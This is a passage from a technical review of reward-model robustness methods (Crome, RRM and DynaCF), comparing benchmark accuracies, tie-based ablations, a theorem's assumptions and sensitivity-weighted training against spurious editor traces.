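| reWordBench, pairwise model | 59.97 | 64.68 | 72.71 |
| reWordBench, Bradley-Terry model | 61.48 | 65.69 | 69.81 |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs, pairwise model | 74.55 | 75.20 | 74.02 |
| RewardBench pairs where the correct response is at least 20 tokens shorter | 65.25 | 68.60 | 83.08 |
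| Factuality part of RewardBench 2 | 58.74 | 55.79 | 65.26 |

Crome has the lowest held-out accuracy of the three pairwise models but does best on the other tests. A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked RRM.

Pairs in which the correct response is shorter are good evidence about length, because a preference for longer text lowers the score on them. The factuality result is the closest to the Apollo problem, and there Crome scored 6.5 points higher than the ordinary model. RRM lost 3 points, as one might expect if relevance training does little to help with errors within an on-topic response. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, however, Crome's accuracy was 61.75 per cent, compared with 63.93 for the ordinary model.

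In one comparison on reWordBench, Crome outperformed RRM by an average of 9.1 points across the benchmark's 23 transformations, but about three fifths of that advantage came from three transformations that add jailbreak instructions to harmful requests. Crome's advantage was 5.6 points on paraphrased examples, and it did 31.1 points worse than RRM when the test appended other code to the responses.

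In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 judged Crome's chosen response better than the ordinary reward model's in 44.8 per cent of cases and worse in 21.9 per cent, with the rest tied. Policies trained with DPO had length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 59.9 per cent with Crome, 56.2 per cent with RRM and 52.4 per cent with the ordinary model.

More data alone does not explain these gains, because RRM's RewardBench score stayed at about 82.6 per cent when it was trained on 50 per cent more examples. Imitating the editor's judgement does not fully explain them either. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the editor, scored only 84.96 per cent on RewardBench when used as the judge, and Crome still reached 85.15 per cent with the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT as editor. The edits for the main experiment cost roughly $120, compared with about $300 to train the RRM baseline.

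### What the ties added

Srivastava and colleagues trained further versions to see which kind of tie works best. For some, they used a language model's paraphrases as ties, which are similar to the ties between originals and sham edits described above. For others, they had the model rewrite the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one and labelled the two a tie. The table gives each version's advantage over RRM in percentage points.

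| Ties added to the degradations and upgrades | RewardBench | Its harder chat pairs | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated questions | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrases | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Rewrites with matching content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated questions and matching rewrites | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

In the paper's charts, only the two versions with unrelated questions beat the version without ties on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the version with only unrelated questions did worse than the version without ties. The charts therefore do not support the paper's claim that every version with ties does better.

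Essentially all of the benefit on RewardBench comes from the harder chat pairs. Ties with unrelated questions raised accuracy on those pairs by 7.7 points, which adds 1.9 points to the average over the benchmark's four parts, the full difference between the two versions. So these ties mostly corrected a weakness that the edited pairs had left in place or made worse.

The paraphrase ties come closest to testing the tie remedy, and they made almost no difference on RewardBench. This is only weak evidence against the remedy, because Crome's upgrades may already have cancelled much of the trace, and the instruction to paraphrase may have left different traces from the instruction to degrade. RewardBench also contains few, if any, responses edited by Crome's pipeline, so a reward model could stop penalising the pipeline's wording without scoring higher on the benchmark.

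For the matching rewrites, Srivastava and colleagues describe an extension that would suit the Apollo pair better. The editor degrades a sound response and then restores the quality it removed, and the restored version is treated as a tie with the original. Both versions would name Collins, but only the restored one would contain the editor's wording. Srivastava and colleagues note that this addresses the unwanted changes that RATE revealed in language models' rewrites.

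### The theorem and its assumptions

In the 2025 preprint, Srivastava and colleagues also present a theorem on why edits to one quality at a time should reveal what matters. It treats every feature as present or absent and divides the features into $k$ causal ones, which determine the true reward, and $\ell$ spurious ones, which do not. A regression then estimates the reward's coefficients from the differences between $m$ edited responses and their originals. The error grows roughly as

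$$\lVert\theta_{\mathcal{N}^c}\rVert_1\left(\frac{1}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

where $\lVert\theta_{\mathcal{N}^c}\rVert_1$ is the total size of the true reward's smaller coefficients, those outside a top group of about $k$. The number of spurious features appears only inside a logarithm, so even a very large number of them would do little harm.

The theorem assumes ideal edits, which switch one causal feature and leave the others unchanged. It also assumes that the spurious features are not affected by the causal ones. A spurious feature such as the opening phrase is then the same in both versions, so its difference is zero. An ideal Apollo corruption would change Collins to Aldrin and nothing else.

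The actual edit breaks both conditions. If every degradation lowers accuracy (coded as −1) and adds the stock phrase (coded as +1), the two columns of differences are exact opposites, and regression cannot determine which one explains the lower reward, however large $m$ is.

Upgrades can fix this, because they change both accuracy and the phrase by +1. With equal numbers of upgrades and degradations, the two columns are uncorrelated. But this argument depends on that balance and on both kinds of edit leaving the same trace, and the theorem covers neither condition. In the ICLR version, Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious features change along with the causal ones. They give this as the reason for adding ties and leave formal guarantees to future work.

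### Giving less weight to sensitive pairs

*DynaCF* changes how much each training pair counts without changing the pair itself. Before training, a program makes up to six variants of each chosen response using rules such as removing bold type, shortening repetitive text or replacing confident phrases with neutral ones. It discards variants that share too few tokens with the original and, for mathematics and code, any variant that loses a number.

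During training, the current reward model scores these variants. If $m$ is the pair's margin and $m_k$ is the margin with variant $k$ in place of the chosen response, the sensitivity of the pair is

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| \;+\; \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{I}[m_k < 0]$$

where $K$ is the number of variants. The second sum counts how often the change reverses the ranking, and $\mu$ sets the extra penalty for that. The pair's loss then receives the weight

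$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - S)$$

so a pair never drops out entirely.

This does nothing for the degradation pair about Apollo. The chosen response is the policy's plain text, so the rules would probably have nothing to change. A pair without variants has a sensitivity of zero, so this one would keep its full weight even though its rejected response opens with the stock phrase. *DynaCF* lists the restriction to chosen responses as a limitation.

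In an improvement pair, the stock phrase is in the chosen response, where a rule could remove it. If the phrase and other wording contribute 4.5 to a margin of 5, and the rules remove all of that wording, the margin falls to 0.5. The sensitivity is 4.5 and the weight drops to 0.1. But if every pair carries the same trace, all the weights drop equally and the split between trace and defect remains 9 to 1. The method helps only when the data also contains pairs without the trace, which then count for up to ten times as much as the pairs with it.

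The experiments used HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, so they tested general surface cues and not traces of corruption. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences in content and style, rose from 69.0 to 73.1 per cent. It rose from 41.3 to 50.0 on the hard pairs and hardly changed on the easy ones. The model's RewardBench score rose from 83.2 to 85.5. The larger Qwen3-8B gained 2.0 points on RM-Bench but only 0.6 on RewardBench and 0.1 on RewardBench 2.

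The sensitivity scores improved accuracy on RM-Bench over ordinary training only when they were updated repeatedly. Accuracy was 66.4 per cent, below ordinary training, when the scores came from the model before training, and 67.7 per cent when they were computed once after a short warm-up. That makes sense if reliance on surface cues develops during training, as it does in the two-feature reward. It is also a reason to doubt filters that rely on a single baseline model from before the edited pairs were added.

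Training directly on the variants as additional pairs lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.4 per cent. The variants kept the label "chosen" when paired with the rejected response, so this did not test ties between a response and its variant. The extra scoring increased training compute by about 12 per cent.

### Benchmark gains and reliance on the trace

None of these studies measures how much a reward model relies on the traces of the editor that made its training pairs. The planted-phrase experiment with RRM comes closest, but the phrase was artificial and appeared in only a tenth of the chosen responses. Crome's test with shorter correct responses measures reliance on length. *DynaCF* reports smaller changes in margin after surface edits, but it made those edits with rules and uses the same kind of edit to set its training weights.

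A paraphrase test such as reWordBench's can also miss the problem. It rewrites both prompts and responses, so if both responses in a pair end up with the same editor's wording, a penalty for that wording cancels out. The reward model can then rank the pair correctly even if it penalises the wording heavily when only one response has it.

Comparing Crome's versions with and without paraphrase ties would be a direct test and take little extra work. If the ties work, the sham edit should account for a smaller share of the margin, while the difference between the sham edit and the corrupted version stays the same or grows. Running both models on labelled errors from the policy would then show whether relying less on the trace improves rankings in actual use.
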